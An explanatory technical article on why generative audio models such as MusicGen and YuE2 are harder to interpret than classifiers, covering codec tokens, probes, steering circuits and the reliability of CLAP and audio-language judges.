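# Interpreting generative audio models: why it is harder than interpreting classifiers, and which methods from vision and language carry over

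## Audio classifiers, audio generators and how their insides are read

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network's internal numbers represent and how they lead to its output. In audio, researchers apply it to two broad kinds of model, classifiers and generators. A classifier maps sound to something else, such as a genre label, a speaker's identity or a transcript. The term also covers encoders, which turn sound into vectors used for such tasks, and the literature often calls the whole group discriminative models. A generator produces new sound. Many generators are autoregressive, meaning they produce a recording one small unit at a time, choosing each unit based on the ones before it.

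Most current audio classifiers and generators are built around a transformer, the network design also used in language models. The two kinds of model differ in the transformer's inputs and outputs.

### One second of speech in a recogniser

One second of speech sampled at 16 kHz is a list of 16,000 numbers, each a measurement of sound pressure. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, point out that speech, unlike text, has neither a vocabulary nor visible boundaries between its parts. A speech model therefore has to shorten the signal and find its own units.

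Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, starts from a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Each frame of the spectrogram covers 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one (*On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations for "In-the-Wild" Cross-Task Downstream Speech Applications*, 2023), so a second of speech becomes about 100 frames. *A comparative analysis between Conformer-Transducer, Whisper, and wav2vec2* (2023) describes a version in which each frame holds 80 numbers, one per frequency band. Two convolution layers blend neighbouring frames, and transformer layers (six in the "base" model) then let each frame use information from all the others.

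A second transformer, the decoder, uses the result to generate the transcript one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) expresses the probability of a transcript y for a sound x as the product P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) and so on. Whisper is thus autoregressive too, but its output is text that anyone can read.

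wav2vec 2.0, an encoder from Facebook's researchers, learns without transcripts at first. Convolution layers turn the waveform into a series of frame vectors, and training hides stretches of that series. The transformer has to pick out the right content for each gap from a set of wrong candidates. Its output for each frame draws on the entire recording, as *w2v-SELD* (2023) notes. To get a recogniser, engineers then train the network further on transcribed speech.

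The same encoder can serve different tasks. Mohamed and colleagues observe that a speech recogniser should keep the words and ignore the voice, while a speaker recogniser should do the reverse. They also observe that an encoder's hidden layers are often more useful than its final output. They call some training methods "generative" because the network learns by reconstructing its input, but an encoder trained this way may not be able to produce new recordings.

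### One second of music in MusicGen

*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) introduced MusicGen, a text-to-music model from Meta. A user types a description, such as "90s rock song with a guitar riff". A pretrained text encoder, T5, turns the words into vectors, and a transformer uses these vectors as it generates codec tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a learned codebook and stands for a few tens of milliseconds of sound, which no human language has a name for.

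The codebooks belong to a separate network, EnCodec. Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, built it to compress audio, in three parts. An encoder shrinks the waveform to a short series of vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with codebook entries, and a decoder turns the entries back into a waveform. All three learn together, under pressure to make the output match the input and to fool auxiliary networks that try to tell the two apart. MusicGen's version takes 32,000 samples a second in mono and makes one vector from every 640, which comes to 50 frames a second. It has four codebooks of 2,048 entries each. (The 24 kHz model of Défossez and colleagues has 75 frames a second and 1,024 entries per codebook, so figures for EnCodec in general may not hold for MusicGen.)

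The four codebooks work by residual vector quantisation, in which each codebook corrects the error that the previous one left. Suppose that a frame is a vector of only two numbers, (3.3, 1.4), and that there are three codebooks with four entries each:

- Codebook 1: (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 0), (0, −4)
- Codebook 2: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1)
- Codebook 3: (0.3, 0.3), (−0.3, 0.3), (−0.3, −0.3), (0.3, −0.3)

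| Codebook | Vector to approximate | Nearest entry | Token | Remaining error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.3, 1.4) | (4, 0) | 1 | (−0.7, 1.4) | 1.57 |
| 2 | (−0.7, 1.4) | (−1, 1) | 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.3) | 1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.10 |

The frame becomes the three tokens 1, 2, 1. To recover it, the decoder side adds the entries, (4, 0) + (−1, 1) + (0.3, 0.3) = (3.3, 1.3), which is close to the original. The first token carries most of the information. The second is a correction added to the first token's entry, so the resulting point depends on both tokens.

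This arrangement keeps the number of stored entries small. A single codebook of the same precision would need an exponentially large number of entries, as *EdgeCodec* (2025) explains. MusicGen stores 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 entries, which can combine into 2,048⁴, or about 17.6 trillion, different frames. The technique remains standard, and *HE-NAC* (2026) extends it by dividing the work among frequency bands.

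One second of music is therefore 50 frames of 4 tokens each, or 200 tokens. Generating them one at a time would take 6,000 steps for a 30-second clip. Copet and colleagues cut this to about 1,500 with a "delay pattern". At step 10, for example, the transformer predicts the first token of frame 10, the second of frame 9, the third of frame 8 and the fourth of frame 7, so each correction comes after the token it corrects. In their tests, listeners rated the quality of this version at 79.7 out of 100, the same as the one-at-a-time version. A version that predicted all four tokens of a frame at once scored 72.2.

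At each step the transformer scores all 2,048 entries of each codebook, and MusicGen draws at random from the 250 with the highest scores, so two runs on the same prompt will normally differ. MusicGen computes the scores with and without the text description and exaggerates the difference so that the music follows the description more closely. Once the tokens are complete, EnCodec's decoder adds up the entries for each frame and produces a waveform with 32,000 samples per second.

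### How other generators divide the work

Jukebox, an earlier music model from OpenAI (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020), also generates tokens, but it uses three transformers. It compresses 44.1 kHz audio at three levels, by factors of 128, 32 and 8, so a second of music takes about 344 tokens at the coarsest level and about 5,500 at the finest. Each level encodes the whole sound independently, unlike the successive corrections in EnCodec. A model with five billion parameters generates the coarse tokens from the artist, the genre and, optionally, lyrics. Two more models, with one billion parameters each, then fill in the finer levels. Each model has a window of 8,192 tokens, which covers about 24 seconds of music at the coarsest level but only 1.5 seconds at the finest, so long-range structure has to come from the coarsest level.

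*CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech generator from Alibaba in which a language model generates 25 speech tokens from the text for each second of audio. A second network turns the tokens into a spectrogram, and a third, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a waveform, so the language model never produces the fine detail of the sound.

Its tokens are also learned differently from EnCodec's. Du and colleagues placed the quantiser inside a speech-understanding model and trained it on about 530,000 hours of labelled speech to transcribe speech and recognise language, emotion, sound events and speaker traits. The tokens should therefore keep what helps with those five tasks, whereas EnCodec's keep what helps to rebuild the waveform. The tokeniser has one codebook, with 6,561 entries according to *PilotTTS* (2026), which reuses it. To encode a frame, the tokeniser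 reduces it to a few numbers and rounds each to one of a few levels. Every possible combination counts as an entry, so there is no need to search for the nearest one. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) has a similar design with ten numbers and three levels, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries, and needs only 12.5 tokens a second.

YuE2 generates whole songs and, unlike the other three, can output part of its plan in a form that musicians can read. *Music Circuit* (Yu, Ma and Xia, 2026) describes how the model takes lyrics and a style description and first writes a score in ABC notation, a text format in which letters stand for notes. It then predicts music tokens from the text and the score. Another branch of the network turns the tokens into continuous acoustic vectors, and a decoder converts these to sound. The developers, m-a-p, list the output as 48 kHz stereo on the page for *YuE2-Vae-legacy*.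 Users can also supply their own score or skip the planning stage.

Diffusion models start with random noise the size of a whole clip and refine all of it together over a number of passes. Each pass produces a cleaner draft of the whole clip rather than predicting a next token. Riffusion, one of the models that Copet and colleagues compared with MusicGen, does this with spectrograms. Its makers fine-tuned an image generator on these pictures of sound. Du and colleagues list two speech models of this type, E2 TTS and F5-TTS, as using 32 network evaluations each. CosyVoice3 and YuE2 combine the two approaches, generating tokens first and then using flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Du and colleagues consider such hybrids the mainstream choice in industry.

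### Layers, heads, neurons and directions

Researchers name the parts of a transformer so they can say where in it something happens. The smallest version of MusicGen, for example, has 300 million parameters and keeps a running vector of 1,024 numbers, called the residual stream, at each step. This vector starts as the sum of the representations of the incoming tokens and a marker for the position, then passes through 24 layers. *Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models* (Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues, 2024) divides each layer into three blocks: self-attention, which brings in information from earlier steps; cross-attention, which brings in information from the text prompt; and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each step by itself. Each block takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it, so what an early layer adds stays available to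 later layers unless another block cancels it.

Attention blocks consist of heads, 16 in this model. Each head computes independently which positions to copy from and what to copy. An MLP consists of neurons, here 4,096 per layer. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. The plural "activations" refers more generally to all the internal numbers a model computes on a particular input, including the residual stream.

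A direction in activation space is a vector with as many numbers as the stream. Multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products gives how far the stream points along that direction. With three numbers instead of 1,024, a stream of (2, 1, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. If the result is regularly high for piano music and low for guitar music, researchers may call this a piano direction. That label is their interpretation, and its reliability depends on the examples they used.

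### Reading activations without generating

Researchers can record a model's activations while it generates audio, but they more often use teacher forcing, in which they give the model a complete sequence of tokens and record its activations without sampling new tokens. This works because no position in an autoregressive transformer can use information from later positions, so a single pass yields the activations for every step.

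Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, did this with synthetic clips of scales, chords and rhythms. They passed each clip through EnCodec and fed the tokens to MusicGen without any text. A four-second clip gives 200 positions, and the small model has 24 layers of 1,024 numbers at each position, or nearly five million numbers in all. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran CosyVoice3's language model the same way on recorded speech and its text.

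Yu and colleagues instead replayed songs that YuE2 had generated. They ran each song once with its style tag and once with an empty tag, keeping the score identical, so any difference in the activations must come from the tag. In free generation, the two runs would soon contain different notes, which would also affect the activations. Replaying the model's own song under its original prompt repeats the steps the model took to generate it, while a recording from elsewhere shows how the model processes music it might never have generated.

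### Present, used, and computed where

Once the activations are on file, an analyst can ask three different things about a property such as "this is piano music".

One question is whether the property is present in the network's activations. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to predict the property from the activations. Wei and colleagues take a probe's accuracy as a sign that the relevant information exists inside the network. This is a modest claim, because the sound of a piano is already in the waveform, and a good enough probe will detect it even in a network that merely passes it along.

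To test whether the model uses the property, researchers intervene on the activations during generation and listen for a change in the output. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues, for instance, ran MusicGen on a prompt for guitar music and replaced one block's output with its average output on piano prompts. If the music then sounds more like piano, the block's output affects the choice of instrument. If nothing changes, the block may be irrelevant, or other blocks may carry the same information.

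Adding a piano direction to the residual stream may well produce piano music, but it doesn't show which heads and neurons normally contribute that direction, because the stream adds their outputs together. Even the smallest version of MusicGen has 98,304 candidate MLP neurons. Yu and colleagues make this objection to earlier work on music models, which found directions and steered with them but did not trace the components behind them. Their method scores each head and neuron by how strongly its output points along a style direction, then switches off the highest-scoring ones to check that the style signal in the stream falls.

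## What an analyst loses when a model generates sound instead of labelling it

To explain a classifier, an analyst can start from its decision. A genre classifier gives a recording a score for "jazz", and the analyst can ask which layers and neurons raised that score. A music generator instead makes a long series of choices among codec tokens, without producing a score for jazz, so the analyst can only judge from the resulting sound whether it is jazz.

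### From ten scores to twelve million

A ten-genre classifier produces ten scores per recording, one for each genre. MusicGen generates a 30-second clip in about 1,500 steps, and each step produces four probability distributions over 2,048 codebook entries. The resulting 12 million or so probabilities are for codebook entries, so none of them gives an analyst the probability of a genre such as jazz.

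One way to handle so many numbers is to compare two conditions, such as a run with a style tag and a run without one. Let P be the model's distribution over the next token with the tag, and Q its distribution without the tag. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far P is from Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over every possible token x. The divergence is zero if the tag makes no difference, and large if the tag makes tokens likely that would otherwise be unlikely.

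The same formula applies to whole pieces, with x standing for a complete sequence of tokens. Nobody can add up every possible sequence, but there is a shortcut. As with Whisper's transcripts, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. Taking logarithms turns the products for P and Q into sums, so the log-ratio for the sequence is the sum of the log-ratios for its steps:

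log [P(sequence) / Q(sequence)] = Σₜ log [P(xₜ | past) / Q(xₜ | past)]

Now average both sides over sequences that the model generates with the tag. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two conditions over whole pieces. On the right, averaging over the token xₜ while holding its past fixed gives the KL divergence at step t. Averaging over the possible pasts then gives the chain rule:

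KL(whole piece) = Σₜ (average KL divergence at step t)

A piece of two tokens, each either A or B, illustrates this. Suppose that at the first step P gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while Q gives 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368. Suppose also that the tag has no further effect after an A, and that after a B, P and Q give the same probabilities as they did at the first step. The second step then adds 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037, for a total of 0.405. Applying the definition directly to the four possible pieces (AA, AB, BA and BB) also gives 0.405.

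An analyst can therefore see which moments of a piece a condition affects. Yu and colleagues did this for the scores that YuE2 writes at the start of a song. On average, the 5% of positions with the highest divergence accounted for 59% of the total divergence. They later used these divergences as weights when extracting a style direction. However, the chain rule averages over pieces written with the tag, and they computed their weights on scores that YuE2 had written without it. The weights therefore show where the tag would have changed an untagged score, which may not be where it matters most in a tagged one.

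KL divergence also does not measure whether people can hear a difference. It may be large when a tag switches the model from one codebook entry to another that sounds almost identical.

### Tokens without names

Researchers who study language models often list the words that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, wanted to do something similar with MusicGen, but each of its tokens covers only about 20 milliseconds, and even a handful is too short for a listener to learn much from. They therefore averaged the activation over whole clips, most of them about 10 seconds long, and used the ten with the highest averages.

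Averaging over a clip hides when the activation occurred, so a direction that responds to cymbal crashes could produce the same ten clips as one that responds to the kind of song that has them. Listening to the clips also takes time. Singh and colleagues estimate that one sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a large set of candidate features, leaves about 655 features to label. Listening to ten clips for each would take about 18 hours, not counting time to think about them, and the work has to be repeated for every layer.

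Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* that because audio is so dense, a model usually has to compress it before treating it as tokens, and that this compression obscures what any single token means. With text, a researcher can replace "doctor" with "nurse" and watch how the output changes, because both words have known meanings. Replacing one audio codebook entry with another is much less informative because the meanings of the entries are unclear.

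### Each output becomes an input

If an analyst changes something inside a classifier, the input recording stays the same. In a generator, each sampled token becomes part of the input to later steps, so a small change can alter everything after it.

Suppose an edited and an unedited run use the same random numbers, and the edit has a 0.02 probability of changing the sampled frame at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that the runs still match after n steps is 0.98ⁿ. At MusicGen's 50 frames a second, the chance that they have diverged is about 50% after 35 steps (0.7 seconds) and over 99.99% after 500 steps (10 seconds).

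Once the two runs differ in one frame, they are continuing different pieces of music. A difference in their activations at the eighth second may come from the edit or from a drum fill that only one of them contains. Teacher forcing avoids this by giving both runs the same tokens, but it shows only the immediate effect of the edit, not how that effect builds up.

YuE2's scores begin with a header that gives the key, so the model samples the key for the whole song within the first few tokens. When Yu and colleagues left the style tag empty, the key depended mainly on the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. With one seed, 12 of 14 scores were in C major, even though the lyrics differed. An analyst who compared one edited song with one unedited song from a different seed might easily conclude that the edit had changed the key.

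### More than one place for a concept to form

YuE2 generates a score, then music tokens, then acoustic vectors, and all three stages have access to the style tag. To find out at which stages the tag matters, Yu and colleagues switched it on or off separately for each one, giving eight combinations. They scored the resulting audio with CLAP, a model that measures how well a sound matches a written description.

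The stages' contributions overlap. Adding the tag to the music-token stage, for instance, gains about a third less once the score reflects the style. Yu and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, which average the gain from each stage over the settings of the other two, weighted so that the shares add up to the full effect. The score stage accounted for 76% of the effect, the music tokens for 23% and acoustic rendering for almost nothing. An analyst who looked for genre only in the music tokens would have missed most of the effect.

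The answer also depends on the concept. To test the singer's gender, Yu and colleagues fixed the musical score and varied the later stages. Switching the description from "male vocal" to "female vocal" changed the CLAP score by 0.123 in the music-token stage and by 0.0018 in acoustic rendering. Because the musical score was fixed, they could not measure how much gender depends on it.

### No correct answer

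A test set for a genre classifier comes with labels. If a researcher switches off a neuron and the model starts to call jazz recordings blues, accuracy falls by an amount everyone can agree on. A request for "a calm piano piece" has no such label, because many different recordings would satisfy it. After editing the model, the researcher needs a listener or an automated measure to assess whether the new recording is still calm, still played on a piano and still as good as before, and errors in those assessments become errors in the study.

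### Text models generate too

Much of this is also true of text models. A chatbot produces a distribution at every step, feeds its own words back into itself and answers requests that have many good answers, yet researchers have studied text models in depth. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues note that interpretability research has focused mainly on text and images. Whisper also has an autoregressive decoder, although it is a recogniser. So generation alone can't fully explain why generative audio models are harder to interpret. A grid helps to separate the causes.

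| | Labelling | Generating |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentiment classifier: readable input, one set of scores, a known answer | Chatbot: readable tokens, but a distribution at every step, feedback and often no single right answer |
| Audio | Genre classifier: one set of scores and a known answer, but input without named units | MusicGen: a distribution at every step, feedback, no single right answer and tokens without names |

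The top row shows that generation adds the long series of distributions, the feedback and, for open-ended requests, the missing answer. Moving down a column shows that audio adds units without names. The number of stages doesn't fit in the grid because it depends on the system's design, and an engineer could also build a text generator in stages.

Whisper belongs with the audio classifiers because of its task. It produces readable text, and a reference transcript shows which words are wrong.

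Text researchers have a further advantage because they can often choose a task with a very short answer. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues list number comparison, pronoun resolution and gender bias among the behaviours that others have traced to parts of language models. For tasks like these, the probabilities of one or two words after the prompt can be enough to show what the model did. The researcher needs no judge and no long generation, so feedback hardly matters. In music generation, by contrast, a researcher can't tell from a single codec token whether a piece is jazz.

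Audio also makes the shared problems larger. Thirty seconds of speech contain roughly 75 words, or perhaps 100 text tokens, but CosyVoice3 uses 750 speech tokens for them. If each step has a 2% chance of a change, two runs have an 87% chance of diverging within 100 steps and are almost certain to diverge within 750.

The score stage of YuE2 supports this division of causes because it generates text inside a music generator. Yu and colleagues could read the key, tempo and metre of every song from the score, and these three settings were enough to identify the right style out of five in 77.1% of cases, against 20% by chance. They had to use CLAP to identify the instruments, since the score doesn't list them.

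### Classifiers as substitute listeners

Vélez Vásquez and colleagues scored their edits to MusicGen with a classifier that recognises 527 kinds of sound, including instruments, genres, speech and environmental noise. Suppose that an edit should turn guitar music into piano music. They measured its effectiveness by how far the odds of "guitar" fall and the odds of "piano" rise:

log [guitar odds before / guitar odds after] − log [piano odds before / piano odds after]

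If the guitar odds fall from 4 to 1 and the piano odds rise from 0.1 to 0.5, the score is ln 4 + ln 5, or about 3.0. If the guitar odds fall from 4 to 0.2 and the piano odds stay at 0.1, the score is again about 3.0. An edit that only removes the guitar can score as well as one that replaces it with a piano, so the two changes need to be reported separately. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues did this and found that most of their effect came from removal.

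They also measured precision, using the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs before and after the edit. A perfect edit would swap the probabilities of guitar and piano and leave the other 525 classes unchanged. All their edits changed considerably more than that, though some of the difference may come from the classifier, which they acknowledge adds noise. They listened to some of the results but ran no listening study, partly because of the cost and partly because the results varied too much for them to choose a representative set.

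A tool that measures one attribute can be easier to trust than a broader one. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) describes using a beat tracker for tempo, a key detector for key and a tagger for instruments. If an edit should change only the tempo, an analyst could run all three to check that the key and instruments did not change as well. There is no comparable tool for "melancholy" or "funk".

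### How well CLAP agrees with listeners

CLAP covers such cases because it accepts any description. It has one encoder for sound and another for text, trained to give similar vectors to a recording and its caption. A clip's CLAP score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the description's vector, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

*Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto et al., 2025) compared these scores with listeners' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well each of 2,405 clips matched its description. For the two CLAP models tested, the rank correlation was 0.280 and 0.278, where 1 would mean the same order as the listeners and 0 no relation. Another measure, Kendall's tau, was 0.192 for both models, which means CLAP would put roughly 60% of pairs of clips in the same order as the listeners, compared with 50% by chance.

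The correlation was higher for synthetic clips, at 0.338, but it ranged from 0.144 to 0.332 among the four generators that produced them. Only about four people rated each clip, so some of the disagreement is noise in the human ratings. Noise can't explain all of it, because the correlation rose to 0.457 when Takano and colleagues trained CLAP further on fewer than 2,000 rated examples. Their clips included everyday sounds as well as music. *RELATE* (2025), which introduced the ratings, also describes a predictor trained on them. Its scores were closer to the listeners' ratings than CLAP's were, and the improvement was particularly large for music.

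CLAP is much better at ranking whole systems than at judging individual clips. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) collected 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people, half of them about which of two clips better fitted a description. They ranked 12 music generators by these votes and by average CLAP score. The versions of CLAP trained on music produced rankings close to the human one. The two results are compatible because errors on individual clips partly cancel in an average.

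Averaging doesn't help if the errors all go in the same direction, as they may for singing. Grötschla and colleagues used ten-second instrumental clips, which have no singing. *YuE* (2025), which describes YuE2's predecessor, compared CLAP with human judgements of how well songs followed instructions and found correlations between −0.25 and 0.14. The paper suggests that CLAP may have had too little singing in its training data. A related model, CLaMP 3, agreed better with the listeners.

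These results are directly relevant to the work of Yu and colleagues, whose main measure is CLAP applied to sung music. Their task is easier than general instruction-following because CLAP only has to pick one of five very different styles. But they used CLAP to select the songs for their dataset, to choose the strength of their edits, and to evaluate those edits, so an edit that exploits a quirk of CLAP would pass at every stage.

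### Language models as judges

The other common substitute is an audio-language model, which takes in a clip and answers questions about it in text. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested five open models of this kind on 2,748 clips that music experts had rated. For musical quality, the best model's ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.31, while a single expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other experts' at 0.61. The paper used four tests to find out what the models' ratings depended on.

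| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the audio and keep the instruction | The correlation with expert quality ratings falls to between 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Play another system's clip for the same prompt | All five models' ratings of fit to the prompt follow the new clip, but only two models' quality ratings do |
| Reverse the order of two clips | The four smaller models pick the same position both times in 69–99% of pairs, and the largest in 25% |
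| Reword the instruction | One model's correlation for quality ranges from 0.00 to 0.25 |

The models therefore use the audio, but when asked which of two clips is better, they may do little more than favour whichever comes second. One model chose the second clip in both orders for 99% of pairs.

The comparison with experts looks different when all the clips come from one system, as they do in an intervention study. In that setting, even a single expert's quality ratings had a correlation of only 0.25 with the other experts' ratings. For fit to the prompt, the best audio-language model reached 0.34 and a single expert 0.33. On this evidence, an analyst can reasonably use such a model to judge whether a clip sounds like metal, but should be wary of using it to judge whether an edit has damaged the music.

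Speech has similar problems. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that replaces the recording with a written description of its acoustic features. When the description contained wrong labels, five of six judges identified the emotion correctly in at most 10% of cases.

Commercial models may do better, although it is hard to say how much better they could be. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that even strong ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro struggle to exceed 80% agreement with human preferences, and describes this as a capability gap. But when three people re-annotated 500 of the pairs, they agreed with the original labels only about 75% of the time. Some of the gap is therefore disagreement among humans, which a better model would not remove.

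Another option is to train a model on human preferences. For *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used comparisons between two clips where they could, because people's absolute ratings drift from one session to the next. Their model predicted the preferred clip in 71% of 2,035 new pairs. It was right about 97% of the time when the two clips' scores were far apart, but no better than chance when they were very close, so an analyst can tell which predictions to ignore. Kim and colleagues also found that optimising a generator for a high score can make other measures worse. An analyst who keeps adjusting an edit until the score stops rising could cause the same problem.

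Using two judges is safer than using one, provided the comparison goes beyond their totals. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash name the style of each song without seeing the prompt, with the options in random order, which rules out some of the shortcuts above. For songs generated with no style tag, CLAP and Gemini each counted 30 hits out of 150. The 150 comes from only 30 songs, each counted once for every target style. CLAP classed 27 of them as pop and 3 as country, while Gemini classed 14 as pop, 15 as country and 1 as metal. They must have disagreed about at least 13 of the 30 songs, although their totals were identical.

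Human listeners disagreed with both CLAP and Gemini when Yu and colleagues compared songs made with a style prompt to songs made without any style text by editing a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons. CLAP scoring gave the circuit 133 hits and the prompt 113, and Gemini scoring gave them 126 and 111. But when eleven listeners were asked which clip was closest to a target style other than pop, they chose the prompt 27 times and the circuit 14 times. For funk, the circuit had 25 CLAP hits to the prompt's 13, but listeners rated the prompt 4.09 out of 5 and the circuit 3.18.

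The listening test is preliminary, and its overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). It also used 20-second clips, and the example clips that introduced each style came from prompted songs. The CLAP results also depend on length. On the first 30 seconds of each song, the prompt had 123 hits and the circuit 122, so the circuit's lead comes from later in the songs. Both methods clearly work, but it would take more listeners to establish that the circuit works better than the prompt.

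### What to compare an edited recording with

Even a perfect judge would only show that a recording sounds like metal. To attribute that sound to the edit, an analyst also needs to know what the model would have produced without it.

The simplest comparison is an unedited run with the same prompt and seed. The two recordings will usually diverge, but they start from the same random draws, and the analyst can count how often the edit changes the verdict. Yu and colleagues matched their runs by lyrics, style and seed. According to CLAP, only the circuit hit the target in 32 cases, and only the prompt did in 12. One seed isn't enough, as the songs in C major show, and Yu and colleagues used two.

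The analyst also needs to test a random edit of the same size as a control, because any large change to the activations may disrupt the model, which might then produce harsh sounds that a judge classes as metal. Yu and colleagues edited other heads and neurons chosen at random, matching their number and the size of the change in each layer, and got 34 hits, compared with 30 for no edit and 133 for the real circuit. When they switched off attention heads instead of adding to them, random heads also changed the output substantially, so that result is weak evidence about the heads they had selected.

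To show that an edit changes the style of a piece, something else about the piece has to stay the same. Yu and colleagues compared the melody of each edited score with that of the unedited score for the same lyrics and seed, and found a similarity of 0.323 in the melodic intervals. As a baseline, they compared unedited scores for the same lyrics across seeds, which gave 0.310. The edited melody was thus about as close to the original as a fresh attempt at the same lyrics would be. The model keeps the lyrics but writes a new tune for them, although the abstract describes the circuit as transferring a piece into the target style.

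Finally, the analyst has to check that the output is still music. Yu and colleagues tried their edit on 16 songs at four times the strength they eventually used. The edit corrupted every score header, but CLAP scoring still gave 11 hits.

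## What probes show about speech encoders and recognisers

Researchers most often probe speech encoders with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer represents phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. The researcher runs labelled recordings through the encoder, keeps its weights frozen and saves the layer's vector h for every frame. The probe turns each vector into one probability per phoneme:

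p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has a row of weights for each phoneme, and b has one number for each, called the bias. Each row acts as a direction in activation space, and its product with h, plus the bias, is that phoneme's score. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Here is an example with a vector of only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and three phonemes:

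| Phoneme | Weights | Bias | Score | Probability | After one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /s/ | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| /m/ | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| /a/ | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The probe gives /s/ the highest probability, but suppose the label is /a/. Training adds a small learning rate × (target − probability) × h to each row of weights, where the target is 1 for the correct phoneme and 0 for the others. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights for /a/ change by 0.1 × (1 − 0.114) × (2, 1) = (0.177, 0.089). The biases change by the same formula without h. The last column gives the new probabilities.

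After training the probe on many frames, the researcher measures its accuracy on new recordings, preferably of new speakers, and repeats the process for every layer. For a property of a whole clip, such as emotion, the researcher can average the frame vectors before training the probe.

### Why speech encoders suit probes

Speech datasets often have transcripts, which software can use to work out when each phoneme starts and ends. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used the Montreal Forced Aligner to get these timings and trained a separate linear probe on each layer of a frozen encoder. TIMIT, a corpus of 630 American speakers, has hand-marked timings. Encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 produce a vector every 20 milliseconds, so most vectors can be matched to a labelled phoneme.

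These encoders process the whole recording, so a frame's vector can also reflect the sounds around it, which helps identify phonemes that depend on their neighbours. An autoregressive generator has no access to later audio, and the property of interest may concern music or speech it hasn't generated yet.

### From sound to words and back

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, wanted to avoid training classifiers, because the results can depend on how the researcher designs them. Their main tool was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares a layer's vectors x with reference vectors y for the same stretches of sound. CCA finds a direction v in the layer and a direction w in the reference that maximise the correlation between v·x and w·y, then a second pair of directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The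 score, which is at most 1, is a weighted average of these correlations, with more weight for directions that account for more of the data.

The reference can be a set of labels. With 39 phonemes, y has 39 numbers: 1 for the current phoneme and 0 for the rest. The direction w then gives each phoneme a value, such as 1 for vowels and 0 for consonants. If the layer's activations along some direction are high for vowels and low for consonants, the correlation will be high. A later pair of directions might separate nasal sounds from the others.

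Pasad and colleagues (2021) used CCA to compare wav2vec 2.0 with spectrograms and with GloVe, a set of word-meaning vectors learned from text. For phonemes and word identity, they clustered the activations and measured how much information the clusters gave about the labels. In the 12-layer model, the early layers were most similar to the spectrogram, phoneme information peaked around layers 6 and 7, and word-meaning information peaked around layers 7 and 8. The later layers became more like the input again, except for the last two. In a 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of speech, phoneme information peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, while word-meaning information was strongest at layers 14 to 16.

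The return towards the input fits the training task, in which the network must identify the features of hidden stretches of sound. But a fall in the score doesn't prove that the network has discarded the information. Pasad and colleagues measured each phoneme only in the middle third of its frames, to limit the influence of neighbouring sounds, and attention may have moved the information to other frames.

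Pasad and colleagues also tested whether the layer profile was useful in practice. The top layers held less information about words and changed most during further training for speech recognition, so they might be a poor starting point for it. Resetting the top three layers to random values before training on ten minutes of transcribed speech reduced the share of words the recogniser got wrong from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of speech, the share fell only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

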